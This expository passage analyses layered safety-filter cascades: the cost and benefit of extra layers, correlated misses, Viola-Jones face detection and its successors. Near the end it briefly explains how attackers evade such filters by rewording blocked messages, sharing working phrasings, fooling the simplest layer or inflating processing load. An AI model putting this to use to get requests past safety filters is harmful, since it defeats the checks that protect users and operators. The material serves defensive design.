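In a clearing cascade, later layers cannot correct an early miss, so each further layer can only add misses. *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024) calculates the effect for two classifiers in sequence. When the second classifier caught half of the harmful cases it received, the pipeline missed about 1.37 times as many cases as the first classifier alone. At a 90% catch rate the ratio was 1.07, and only a perfect second classifier added no misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Progressive Filtering* (Armano, 2016) describes the same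 weakness in systems that sort documents down a tree of topics.

### When one more layer pays

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that, in security, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The expected loss gives a way to calculate it. Take a blocking cascade and add a layer at the end. The new layer receives only survivors, a share $b'$ of which are harmful. Let $q$ be the share of harmful survivors that it misses, $g$ the share of harmless survivors that it flags, and $c$ its processing cost. It lowers the expected loss if

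$$b'(1-q)\,L_m > c + (1-b')\,g\,L_f.$$

The left side is the average loss the layer prevents per survivor, and the right side is what it adds in processing and wrong blocks. Neither side includes the layer's miss rate on raw traffic.

Suppose the same million daily messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and the service has three independent layers, each with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Running any layer on one message costs a hundredth of a cent, and each wrong block costs the service ten cents.

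| Layer | Harmful messages stopped | Harmless messages wrongly blocked | Loss per miss at which the layer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 9,990 | $1.22 |
| Second | 90 | 9,890 | $12.09 |
| Third | 9 | 9,791 | $119.67 |

Each layer wrongly blocks nearly as many messages as the one before it but stops only a tenth as many harmful ones. The third layer runs about 979,000 times to stop nine harmful messages, and for each one it stops, it blocks 1,088 harmless ones. That may be well worth it if the nine messages are requests for help with a biological weapon, but not if they are insults.

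If the third layer missed 70% of the harmful messages that got past the first two layers, instead of 10%, it would stop three of them instead of nine, and its break-even point would rise to $359. It would still catch 90% of a test set of raw harmful messages, so that test result is weak evidence of how many survivors it stops.

Measuring $q$ on live traffic is difficult because harmful survivors are rare. The first layer lets through 989,110 messages, of which 100 are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 survivors contains about one harmful message. An operator can instead run all the layers on a collection of known attacks and estimate $q$ from the attacks that the earlier layers miss. This estimate applies to attacks like those in the collection.

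In the clearing design, adding a layer instead reduces wrong blocks and increases misses. Two clearing layers with the same error rates leave 810 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones flagged. A third layer would clear 99 of the harmless messages but also let 81 harmful ones through. If each wrong block costs ten cents, the third layer is worth adding only if a miss costs less than about 12 cents, unless the layer also saves processing by running before a more expensive one.

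### How the mix of survivors changes

The odds that an input is harmful change at each layer by a simple factor, which comes from Bayes' rule. One multiplies the old odds by the share of harmful inputs that go on, divided by the share of harmless inputs that go on:

$$\text{blocking: } \frac{m}{1-f} = \frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 0.101, \qquad \text{clearing: } \frac{1-m}{f} = \frac{0.9}{0.01} = 90.$$

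| Odds of harmful to harmless | Blocking cascade | Clearing cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traffic | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
| After one layer | 1 to 9,890 | 1 to 11 |
| After two layers | 1 to 97,912 | 8 to 1 |
| After three layers | 1 to 969,329 | 730 to 1 |

Each blocking layer receives cleaner traffic than the one before it, so a smaller share of the messages it blocks are harmful. That share is 8.3% for the first layer and 0.09% for the third, which is slightly lower than the 0.1% in raw traffic. In the clearing cascade, by contrast, the last layer's flags are almost all correct, because two earlier layers have already flagged the same messages.

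These factors again assume that the layers err independently on harmful messages and on harmless ones. But the harmful messages that get past a filter are not a random sample. A word list misses messages that avoid its words, and these are likely to include misspelt, translated or carefully indirect messages that are also hard for a classifier to detect.

### Correlated misses between two layers

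For two layers, a single number measures how far the misses overlap. Let $X_1$ be 1 if the first layer misses a randomly chosen harmful input and 0 if it catches it, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second layer. The product $X_1X_2$ is 1 only when both miss, so the joint miss rate is its average, which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = m_1m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

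A variable that is 1 with probability $m$ and 0 otherwise has variance $m(1-m)$. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity to analyse stacks of jailbreak defences. The identity is exact only when both layers judge the same unaltered input.

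With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09, and 1,000 harmful messages fare as follows:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate among survivors | Harmful messages the second layer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 63 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% | 36 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second layer's break-even point rises from $12 to about $30 per miss. The layer may still be worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the miss rate whenever it catches anything the first lets through.

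The second layer misses 10% of all harmful messages in every row, so if it catches a smaller share of those the first layer misses, it must catch a larger share of those the first layer catches. At a correlation of 0.3, these shares are 63% and 93%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medical tests. When two tests tend to agree, the second becomes less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first and more sensitive among those who tested positive. A blocking cascade uses the second layer on messages the first layer did not flag, and a clearing cascade uses it on messages the first layer flagged.

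Correlated misses therefore help a clearing cascade catch harmful messages. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which covers tests for an intestinal disease of sheep, gives the covariance formulas for both designs. With the error rates used here, two clearing layers miss 19% of harmful messages if they are independent and 13.6% if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. But if their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.6, the clearing cascade's false-alarm rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.6%, while a blocking cascade's falls from 1.99% to about 1.4%. Ideally, a blocking cascade's layers would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless messages.

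The same correlation $\rho$ can mean quite different amounts of overlap between two layers' misses, depending on their miss rates. Two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other 1%, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.30, and at that maximum every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one. If both miss 10%, the second layer still catches most of the first one's misses when $\rho$ is 0.30. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* therefore sets the covariance as a fraction of its possible range. Halfway between zero covariance and the maximum, which the paper treats as moderate dependence, two 10% layers jointly miss 5.5%.

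The layers' misses can also be negatively correlated, which gives a blocking cascade a lower miss rate than independence would. Fanshawe and colleagues give the extreme case of two medical tests that always disagree, so one or the other catches every sick patient. Negative correlation helps little when the layers are already fairly accurate. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful messages but never miss the same one, the correlation is only −0.11, and their joint miss rate is zero instead of the 1% expected under independence. Complete overlap would raise it to 10%.

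With three layers, pairwise correlations no longer determine how many harmful messages get past every layer. Suppose each layer misses 10% of them and each pair jointly misses exactly 1%, so that all three correlations are zero. The share missed by all three layers could be as high as 1% or as low as zero. If the layers were fully independent, it would be 0.1%.

### Why independently built layers still fail together

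Reliability engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that the programs generally would not fail independently, even if the teams worked in perfect isolation.

Applied to filters, their argument runs as follows. Imagine all the filters that engineers might build for a given task, each with some probability of being the one they actually build. The *difficulty* $\theta(x)$ of a harmful input $x$ is the probability that a filter drawn from this population misses it. Two filters drawn separately both miss $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because for a fixed input the two draws have nothing to do with each other. The joint miss rate is the average of this over all harmful inputs:

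$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big).$$

The first term is the square of the average miss rate, which is how often both layers would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all harmful inputs are equally difficult. So even if the layers miss independently on each input, their misses are correlated across inputs that vary in difficulty.

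Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

With larger differences in difficulty, the gap is much wider. Suppose filters miss 90% of harmful messages only 2% of the time and the other 10%, perhaps those written in code, 82% of the time. The average miss rate is 10%. The joint miss rate of two layers is

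$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 = 6.8\%,$$

almost seven times the 1% that independence predicts. Of 1,000 harmful messages, 900 are easy and 100 hard. The first layer misses 18 easy ones and 82 hard ones, so the hard messages have gone from a tenth of the harmful traffic to more than four-fifths of it. The second layer catches nearly all of the 18 and misses about 67 of the 82.

In this model the correlation between two layers is $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the average miss rate. Here it is 0.64. If the first layer misses an input, the second also misses it with probability $p + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)/p$, or 68%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the reasoning with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Likewise, a miss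 by the first filter is evidence that the input is hard to classify, so the second is more likely to miss it.

Assuming the layers are independent overstates what the second layer adds, but it can understate what the third adds. In the example, the second layer stops 32 harmful messages instead of 90. That leaves 68 for the third layer, which stops about 12 instead of 9. After that, the number each layer stops falls slowly. Three independent layers would bring the miss rate down to 0.1%, but here it takes 24 layers to get below that level, because each one lets through 82% of the hard messages it receives.

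Even accurate filters can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs with an average failure rate of about 0.02%, in which no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee themselves calculated the effect for programs that decide by majority vote. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, compared with five under the independence formula.

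*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for guardrails on generative AI, bounds the probability that every layer misses a harmful input when a common cause can make all detectors unreliable at once. If that cause is present with probability at most $\gamma$ and the layers otherwise miss independently with probabilities of at most $\varepsilon_j$, the joint miss rate is at most $\gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j \varepsilon_j$. With $\gamma = 1\%$ and three layers with $\varepsilon_j = 10\%$, the bound is 1.1%, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 1%. A lower bound than that requires reducing the common cause, for example by giving one layer a different way of reading the input.

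### From averages to two particular filters

The Eckhardt–Lee result concerns the average over all pairs of filters that engineers might have built, so any particular pair can do better or worse. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an experiment that shows this variation. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and could firmly reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

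For two existing filters, the joint miss rate is again the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, but now each filter either misses a given input or doesn't. The covariance can be negative, and if the filters have no misses in common, the joint miss rate is zero. One can measure the joint miss rate directly by running both filters on the same harmful inputs and counting those that both miss.

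If only separate test results are available, for example from two vendors, results broken down by category can still give an estimate of the joint miss rate. For each category of harmful input, one multiplies the two miss rates together and by the category's share of harmful traffic, then adds up the results. Littlewood and colleagues call the total a claim limit because the true joint miss rate will usually be higher, since difficulty also varies within each category and makes the misses overlap more.

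With the easy and hard messages above as the two categories, the total is 6.8%. Suppose instead that 82% of the hard messages always get past both filters, and both filters always catch the rest. Each filter's miss rate in each category would stay the same, but the joint miss rate would be 8.2%.

### Layers built to be different

Eckhardt and Lee draw both filters from one population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied what happens when a manager deliberately has the two versions built by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate becomes

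$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big).$$

When two layers are built by different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose half of the harmful messages are typed and half are pictures of text. Filters built by method A miss 2% of the typed messages and 18% of the pictures, and filters built by method B do the reverse, so each filter misses 10% overall. Two layers built by the same method jointly miss 1.64%, but one layer from each method jointly miss $0.02 \times 0.18$, or 0.36%, well below the 1% that independence predicts.

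Even when the covariance is positive, mixing equally good methods is a safe choice on average. The square $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, and averaging it over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_A^2] + \mathbb{E}[\theta_B^2]\big).$$

The mixed pair therefore has a joint miss rate no higher than the average of the two same-method pairs. Littlewood and Miller also considered systems with more than two versions that fail only if every version fails. If the methods are otherwise equally good, the best plan is to use every available method and spread the versions over them as evenly as possible. For example, with five layers and three methods, building two layers with A, two with B and one with C is better than building three with A and one with each of the others.

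If one method is much worse overall, combining it with a better method can miss more harmful inputs than using the better method in both layers. Suppose method A misses 2% of typed messages and 8% of pictures, while method B misses 30% and 10%. The covariance is negative because B does best where A does worst. But two A layers together miss 0.34%, while an A layer and a B layer together miss 0.7%.

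The advantage of mixing methods also depends on the blocking rule. Suppose three groups of messages each make up 1% of harmful traffic. Methods A and B both miss the first group, A and C the second, and B and C the third, so each method misses 2%. If a flag from any one layer is enough to block a message, a cascade with one layer of each kind catches everything. If two of the three layers must flag a message to block it, the same cascade misses all three groups, or 3%, while three A layers would miss only 2%.

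Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for the other experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They currently see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

There is a general reason to expect a positive covariance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that the covariance can't be negative if both difficulty functions rise with some common underlying difficulty. If we draw two harmful inputs $x$ and $y$ at random, the harder one is at least as hard as the other for both methods, so the product $[\theta_A(x)-\theta_A(y)][\theta_B(x)-\theta_B(y)]$ is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance.

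Ghanem applies the model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. If both come from the same family of models or learned from the same data, the checker may tend to miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce, so using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for systems that build, defend and test software together, though there is evidence that separately generated programs share failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs written by AI agents failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

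Maintenance can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the two models to programs that improve through debugging, and examines a trade-off between the reliability of each version and the diversity between versions. A service that retrains all its filters on the same newly discovered attacks faces a similar trade-off, because each filter improves but the remaining attacks are more likely to get past all of them.

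## Cascades trained from data: the Viola–Jones detector and its successors

Engineers can train the layers of a cascade one after another, so that each new layer learns from inputs that the earlier ones got wrong. The best-known cascade of this kind is a face detector by Paul Viola and Michael Jones. Their paper *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) presented the first version, and their *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004) described a slightly revised one in more detail.

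The detector moves a square window across a photograph at many positions and sizes and decides whether each window contains a face. Almost none do. The main test set contains 507 faces in 130 photographs, and a fine scan of them produces about 75 million windows, or 148,000 per face. Harmful messages in the chat-service example are much more common, at one in a thousand.

The Viola–Jones detector is a clearing cascade, since any layer can discard a window as a non-face. Faces correspond to harmful messages in a safety filter. The papers give detection rates, which are 100% minus the miss rate.

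### Boosted features

Each layer computes *features*, which are differences between the summed pixel values of neighbouring rectangles in the window. One useful feature compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually brighter, and another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

To compute the sums quickly, the detector first builds a table in which each pixel's entry is the sum of all pixel values above and to the left of it. The sum over any rectangle then takes four lookups, adding the entries at the bottom-right and top-left corners and subtracting those at the other two. A feature needs six to nine lookups whatever its size, so large windows take no more work than small ones.

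A window of 24 by 24 pixels has about 160,000 possible features, far too many to compute for every window. Viola and Jones selected a few of them with AdaBoost, a *boosting* algorithm, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Here each weak classifier compares a single feature with a threshold. The algorithm starts with a weight on every training example and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the feature and threshold with the lowest weighted error $\varepsilon_t$.
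2. Give that weak classifier a vote of $\alpha_t = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
3. Multiply the weights of the examples it classified correctly by $\frac{\varepsilon_t}{1-\varepsilon_t}$, and rescale all weights to add up to 1.

A weak classifier with a 10% error gets a vote of 2.2, and one with a 40% error gets 0.41. After the third step, the examples that the newly chosen classifier got right have the same total weight as those it got wrong. Its feature is therefore no better than chance on the reweighted examples, so the next round has to choose a feature that adds new information. The finished classifier adds up the votes for "face" and by default flags the window if they make up at least half of the total vote.

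A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and raised a false alarm on one non-face in 14,084. Viola and Jones wanted a false-alarm rate closer to one in a million, but adding features would have slowed the classifier, which already took 0.7 seconds per image.

### Per-layer targets and training on survivors

A much smaller classifier can discard many non-faces without losing faces, even though it can't separate the two well. Viola and Jones took a classifier with only two features and lowered its threshold until it flagged every face in a validation set. At that threshold, it also flagged about half of the non-faces (40% in the 2001 paper). The classifier takes about 60 processor instructions per window and halves the work for later stages.

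They built the cascade by setting a target for each layer. Let $d_i$ be the share of faces reaching layer $i$ that it flags, and $f_i$ the share of non-faces reaching it that it flags. The rates of the whole cascade are

$$D = \prod_i d_i, \qquad F = \prod_i f_i.$$

These are the clearing formulas, except that each layer's rates are calculated only over the windows it receives, so the products are exact even if the layers' errors are correlated.

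If each of ten layers keeps 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces, the cascade finds about 90% of faces ($0.99^{10}$) and raises false alarms on about 6 in a million non-faces ($0.3^{10}$). A layer can easily reach a 30% false-alarm rate. Keeping 99% of faces is harder, and layers in longer cascades must keep even more to find the same share overall. With 38 layers at 99%, a cascade would find only 68% of faces. To find 90%, the layers must keep an average of about 99.7% each.

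The training loop works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable $f$ and lowest acceptable $d$ for a layer, and a target false-alarm rate for the whole cascade.
2. Start a new layer and add features to it with AdaBoost. After each addition, lower the layer's threshold until it meets the detection target on a validation set. Stop adding features once it also meets the false-alarm target.
3. If the cascade still raises too many false alarms, run it on photographs without faces. Every window it flags is a false alarm, and these windows become the non-face examples for the next layer.

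Every layer is trained on the same face examples. The non-face examples for each later layer are the ones that all earlier layers misclassified as faces, so the task gets harder. At the same detection rate, a later layer has a higher false-alarm rate than an earlier one of the same size, and it needs more features to bring that rate down.

Viola and Jones had about 350 million non-face windows, far more than they could use to train a single large classifier. This loop also let them, in effect, search all of these windows and train the late layers on the few thousand that the existing cascade got wrong.

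Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature layers. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup was the most possible, because every window has to go through the first 20 features. The single classifier benefited from the cascade, because it was trained on all the hard examples the cascade had collected. Viola and Jones note that it would have been difficult to choose a good training set without those examples.

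In 2001, Viola and Jones wrote that their cascade provided statistical guarantees that discarded regions were unlikely to contain a face. But in 2004, they said it was unclear whether adjusting a threshold after training preserves AdaBoost's guarantees. The evidence for the low miss rate therefore comes from the validation set, as it would for a safety filter.

### How fast and accurate the detector was

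The final detector has 6,060 features in 38 layers, with 2, 10, 25, 25, 50, 50 and 50 features in the first seven. On the test photographs, it computed an average of 8 features per window, or about one in 760. The 2001 version had 6,061 features, with one in the first layer, and computed an average of 10 per window.

The average of 8 features per window is slightly lower than the stated pass rates imply. The first layer passes about half of non-faces and the second about a fifth of what it receives, so by the expected-cost formula the first three layers alone should need $2 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 25 = 9.5$ features per window. Viola and Jones note that the number of features depends on the images being scanned, and non-faces in the test photographs were presumably easier to reject than those behind the stated rates.

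On a 700 MHz desktop processor, the detector scanned an image of 384 by 288 pixels in 0.067 seconds. It was about 600 times as fast as a detector by Schneiderman and Kanade, and about 15 times as fast as one by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, itself a two-layer cascade that used a fast neural network to select regions for a slower one.

The test on the 507 faces gave these detection rates:

| False detections in 130 images | Viola–Jones | Three Viola–Jones detectors, two must agree | Rowley–Baluja–Kanade |
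|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% |

The cascade was better than Rowley's older detector except when limited to ten false detections. The Rowley figures come from several versions of that detector, so they don't show the trade-off for a single system. Schneiderman and Kanade's much slower detector found 94.4% of faces with 65 false detections, against 92.0% for the cascade. The detection rates in the 2001 paper are for the fine scan, while the time of 0.067 seconds is for a coarser scan that examines a quarter as many windows. Viola and Jones say the coarser scan is only slightly less accurate.

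Allowing 422 false detections instead of 167 raised the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points, to 94.1%. Lowering the last layer's threshold as far as possible has the same effect as removing that layer, and it doesn't recover the faces that earlier layers discarded. Finding more of those faces requires loosening the earlier layers too.

Having three detectors vote helped only a little. Viola and Jones attribute this to correlated errors, which one would expect from three similarly trained cascades.

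### Boosting that counts misses more heavily

AdaBoost is designed to reduce both misses and false alarms, but a clearing layer should above all avoid misses. Lowering the threshold after training helps, but AdaBoost has by then selected features that reduce both kinds of error. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones changed the algorithm so that it weights a miss $k$ times as heavily as a false alarm.

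Viola and Jones give faces extra weight by spreading a factor of $k$ evenly over the rounds of AdaBoost. With $k = 16$ and four features, for example, they would double the relative weight of faces before each round. Applying the whole factor at the start has little effect, because AdaBoost rebalances the weights after every round, so the extra weight influences only the first feature.

At a 99% detection rate, this reduced the false alarms of a four-feature classifier by about 20%. In full cascades, it halved false detections at a 91% detection rate. The second comparison is less controlled because the two cascades had different numbers of layers (38 and 34) and each was trained on non-face examples collected separately. Viola and Jones call such comparisons useful but potentially risky.

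### Keeping the score between layers

In the original cascade, each layer starts its score from zero, so the sixth layer's score doesn't reflect whether a window passed the first five easily or barely.

Suppose a cascade has two layers, and each passes only windows that score above 0. Window X scores 0.1 in both layers. Window Y scores −0.1 in the first and would score 3 in the second. The cascade flags X and discards Y, although Y has much more evidence in its favour. A detector that keeps a running total could discard windows below −0.5 after the first layer and below 1 after the second. It would then keep Y, with a total of 2.9, and discard X, with a total of 0.2.

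A *soft cascade* uses such a running total. It is one long boosted classifier without separate layers, and it can discard a window after any feature if the total so far is too low. In *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*, Bourdev and Brandt (2005) aimed for a detector that is easier to train and adjust. Theirs matched the speed and detection rate of the best published detectors with fewer features. The operator can also quickly calibrate it for a chosen detection rate, false-alarm rate or speed, and see the trade-offs among the three for a given classifier.

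In 2004 Viola and Jones considered stopping a large classifier early based on its partial sums. They objected that such a classifier would have to train on a fixed set of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 non-faces, whereas the late layers of their cascade could draw on hundreds of millions.

Šochman and Matas (2005), in *WaldBoost*, kept the running score but removed rejected non-faces during training, so later features were still trained on the examples that remained. To decide quickly while controlling the error rate, they adapted Abraham Wald's sequential test, which stops gathering evidence once there is enough to decide. The detector discards a window once the evidence so far is at least $1/\alpha$ times as likely for a non-face as for a face, where $\alpha$ is the share of faces it may lose. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the evidence has to be at least 100 times as likely for a non-face.

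This rule limits the share of faces lost over the whole sequence. At each exit, the share of all faces discarded is at most $\alpha$ times the share of all non-faces discarded. The shares of non-faces add up to at most 100%, so the detector loses at most a share $\alpha$ of faces, however many exits it has. With per-layer targets, losses grow with the number of layers, and 38 layers that each keep 99% of faces lose almost a third of them in total. In practice the detector has to estimate the likelihoods from its running score on training data, so the limit is only as accurate as those estimates.

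For face detection, Šochman and Matas let the classifier stop early only to reject a window as a non-face. A window with a face goes through every feature, which adds little to the average time because faces are rare. They report state-of-the-art detection results.

### Choosing layers by what they cost

The engineer sets the per-layer targets for the training loop. Viola and Jones chose the size of the first seven layers by hand, partly by trial and error, and wrote that finding the best combination of layers, features and thresholds is a tremendously difficult problem.

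Equal targets for every layer can waste a lot of processing. Suppose a small layer with a cost of 2 comes before a large one with a cost of 100, and the engineer can set their thresholds in two ways (the figures are invented):

| Setting | Small layer keeps | Large layer keeps | Faces found | False alarms | Cost per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detection targets | 99% of faces, 50% of non-faces | 99% of faces, 1% of non-faces | 98.0% | 0.5% | 52 |
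| Unequal targets | 98.1% of faces, 30% of non-faces | 99.9% of faces, 1.67% of non-faces | 98.0% | 0.5% | 32 |

Both settings produce the same number of errors, but the unequal one requires almost 40% less processing. It allows nearly all of the misses to happen in the small layer, where allowing them reduces the large layer's work the most.

An algorithm can find such trades only if it considers the layers together. Pang, Cao and Li (2015), in *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning*, review several attempts. An early method by Chen and Yuille took processing time into account but required each layer to keep every face, so it missed opportunities to save time. A later one called Cronus trains the cascade on a single objective that trades training error against processing cost. In simplified form, such an objective is

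$$\text{training error} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much error one unit of processing is worth. This has the same structure as the expected loss that puts a price on misses and wrong blocks. A larger $\lambda$ gives a faster cascade that makes more errors. Under this objective, the algorithm can accept a few extra misses in one layer if the time saved elsewhere is worth more, which the original loop with its fixed targets cannot do.

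Pang and colleagues separate the two goals. They assume that one accurate boosted classifier with $T$ features has already been trained, and they look for the way to cut it into layers that requires the least computation. With a single cut after $r$ features, the cascade discards a window early if even the highest possible score on the remaining features couldn't bring the total above the final threshold. All other windows go through the full classifier.

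Let $s(r)$ be the share of non-faces that the first $r$ features settle, and $c$ the small cost of comparing a total with a threshold, with the cost of one feature as the unit. The average cost per non-face is

$$f(r) = s(r)\,(r+c) + \big(1-s(r)\big)(T+2c).$$

With a 1,000-feature classifier, and ignoring $c$, a non-face window needs 109 features on average if the first 10 are enough to reject 90% of non-faces. The average is 59.5 if the first 50 reject 99%, and 204 if the first 200 reject 99.5%. A later cut sends fewer windows through the full classifier, but it also computes more features for easy windows that could have been rejected sooner.

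Pang and colleagues proved that there is exactly one best cut if each extra feature settles fewer additional windows than the one before. The slope of the cost curve is

$$f'(r) = s(r) - s'(r)\,(T+c-r).$$

The slope is negative at $r=0$ and positive at $r=T$. It rises in between because $s(r)$ grows while $s'(r)$ and $T+c-r$ both shrink, so it crosses zero once.

They extended the result to two cuts, gave a procedure for adding more, and showed that adding a cut moves the earlier ones forward. They also proved that each layer should add more new features than the last, a pattern Viola and Jones had arrived at by experiment. The result for the cuts doesn't extend to the thresholds, for which they offered an effective but not globally optimal method.

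The early-exit rule would be safe if it used the highest score that the remaining features could give, but it would then save much less computation. If the final threshold is halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores, no window can exit until the features computed so far account for half of the total weight. Pang and colleagues note that the highest remaining score can easily be computed from training samples. That allows earlier exits, but a face unlike those in the samples might score higher on the remaining features than any sample did, so the cascade could reject a face that the full classifier would have found.

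### Running out of examples

Each layer trains on the non-faces that earlier layers passed, so its examples are harder but also scarcer. In the 2004 detector, Viola and Jones used at most 6,000 non-faces per layer. If each layer passes 30% of non-faces, only about 2,100 of 350 million windows remain after ten layers. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, 350 would remain, and finding 6,000 examples for another layer would take six billion windows. With so few examples and 160,000 features to choose from, AdaBoost can easily find features that separate the training set by chance.

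A running score eases starvation because late features only have to correct a total built up by all the earlier ones, whereas a layer that starts from zero has to relearn how to recognise a face using a small and unusual set of non-faces. Dividing a finished classifier into layers avoids starvation entirely, because all its features were trained on the same examples. However, a fixed training set is likely to contain few of the rare windows that cause the last false alarms, an objection Viola and Jones raised against large single classifiers.

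### What carries over to safety filters

The same approach works beyond rectangle features and faces. Viola and Jones note that almost any type of classifier can serve as a layer if its processing time and detection rate can be adjusted. Angelova, Krizhevsky and colleagues later used deep neural networks in *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection With Deep Network Cascades*. A clearing cascade for messages can likewise have a small first layer with a low threshold and larger layers trained on the false alarms that remain.

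Collecting those false alarms is harder for messages. Viola and Jones searched photographs they knew contained no faces, so they could automatically label every detection as an error. A chat service can't do that with its ordinary traffic, which includes harmful messages. In the running example, two clearing layers leave about 100 harmless messages and 810 harmful ones. A team that labelled all of these as false alarms would train its third layer to clear harmful messages. The team needs either messages it knows are harmless or people to review the ones that remain.

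Checking that a layer meets a high detection target also requires many harmful examples. A layer that catches all 300 attacks in a validation set could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, since a layer with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. Ten layers that each passed this test could together miss almost 10% of attacks.

In a blocking cascade, each new layer should instead learn from harmful messages that the earlier layers missed, which directly targets its miss rate on such messages. These attack examples run out as layers are added. If the first two layers each miss 10% of 1,000 known attacks, the third has only 10 to learn from when the misses are independent, and 64 when their correlation is 0.6.

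The assumption that nobody chooses the inputs in order to get through doesn't carry over to safety filtering. Viola and Jones write that the cascade's expected behaviour depends on "the distribution of image windows in a typical test set". A person whose message is blocked can reword it, whereas a photograph doesn't change in response to a face detector. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting past a layer, the chance that at least one of 100 would get past it is about 63%. An attacker who learns from the refusals should need fewer attempts, and can then share the wording that worked.

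Clearing cascades are especially exposed to deliberate evasion, because an attacker has to fool only one layer, and the first is usually the simplest. The Viola–Jones face detector usually fails if something covers the eyes, while a covered mouth makes little difference. This causes occasional errors in ordinary photographs, but someone who wanted to avoid detection would only need to wear sunglasses.

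An attacker can also increase the amount of processing. A window that passes every layer requires 6,060 features, compared with an average of 8. In the chat-service example, the clearing cascade uses an average of about 2 units of processing per message, but a message that reaches the language model uses 1,011. If an attacker wrote harmless messages that triggered the first two layers, and these made up 1% of traffic, the average would rise to about 12 units, even if the language model cleared all of them.

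## Theory of deferral: when a cheap classifier should pass an input on

After training a cascade, an operator still has to choose which inputs each layer should classify itself and which it should *defer*, or pass to the next layer. Most cascades defer an input when the current classifier has low confidence in its prediction. This often works well, but the best rule also depends on how much more likely the next classifier is to classify that input correctly and on which kind of error is worse.

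### Wald's test and Chow's rule

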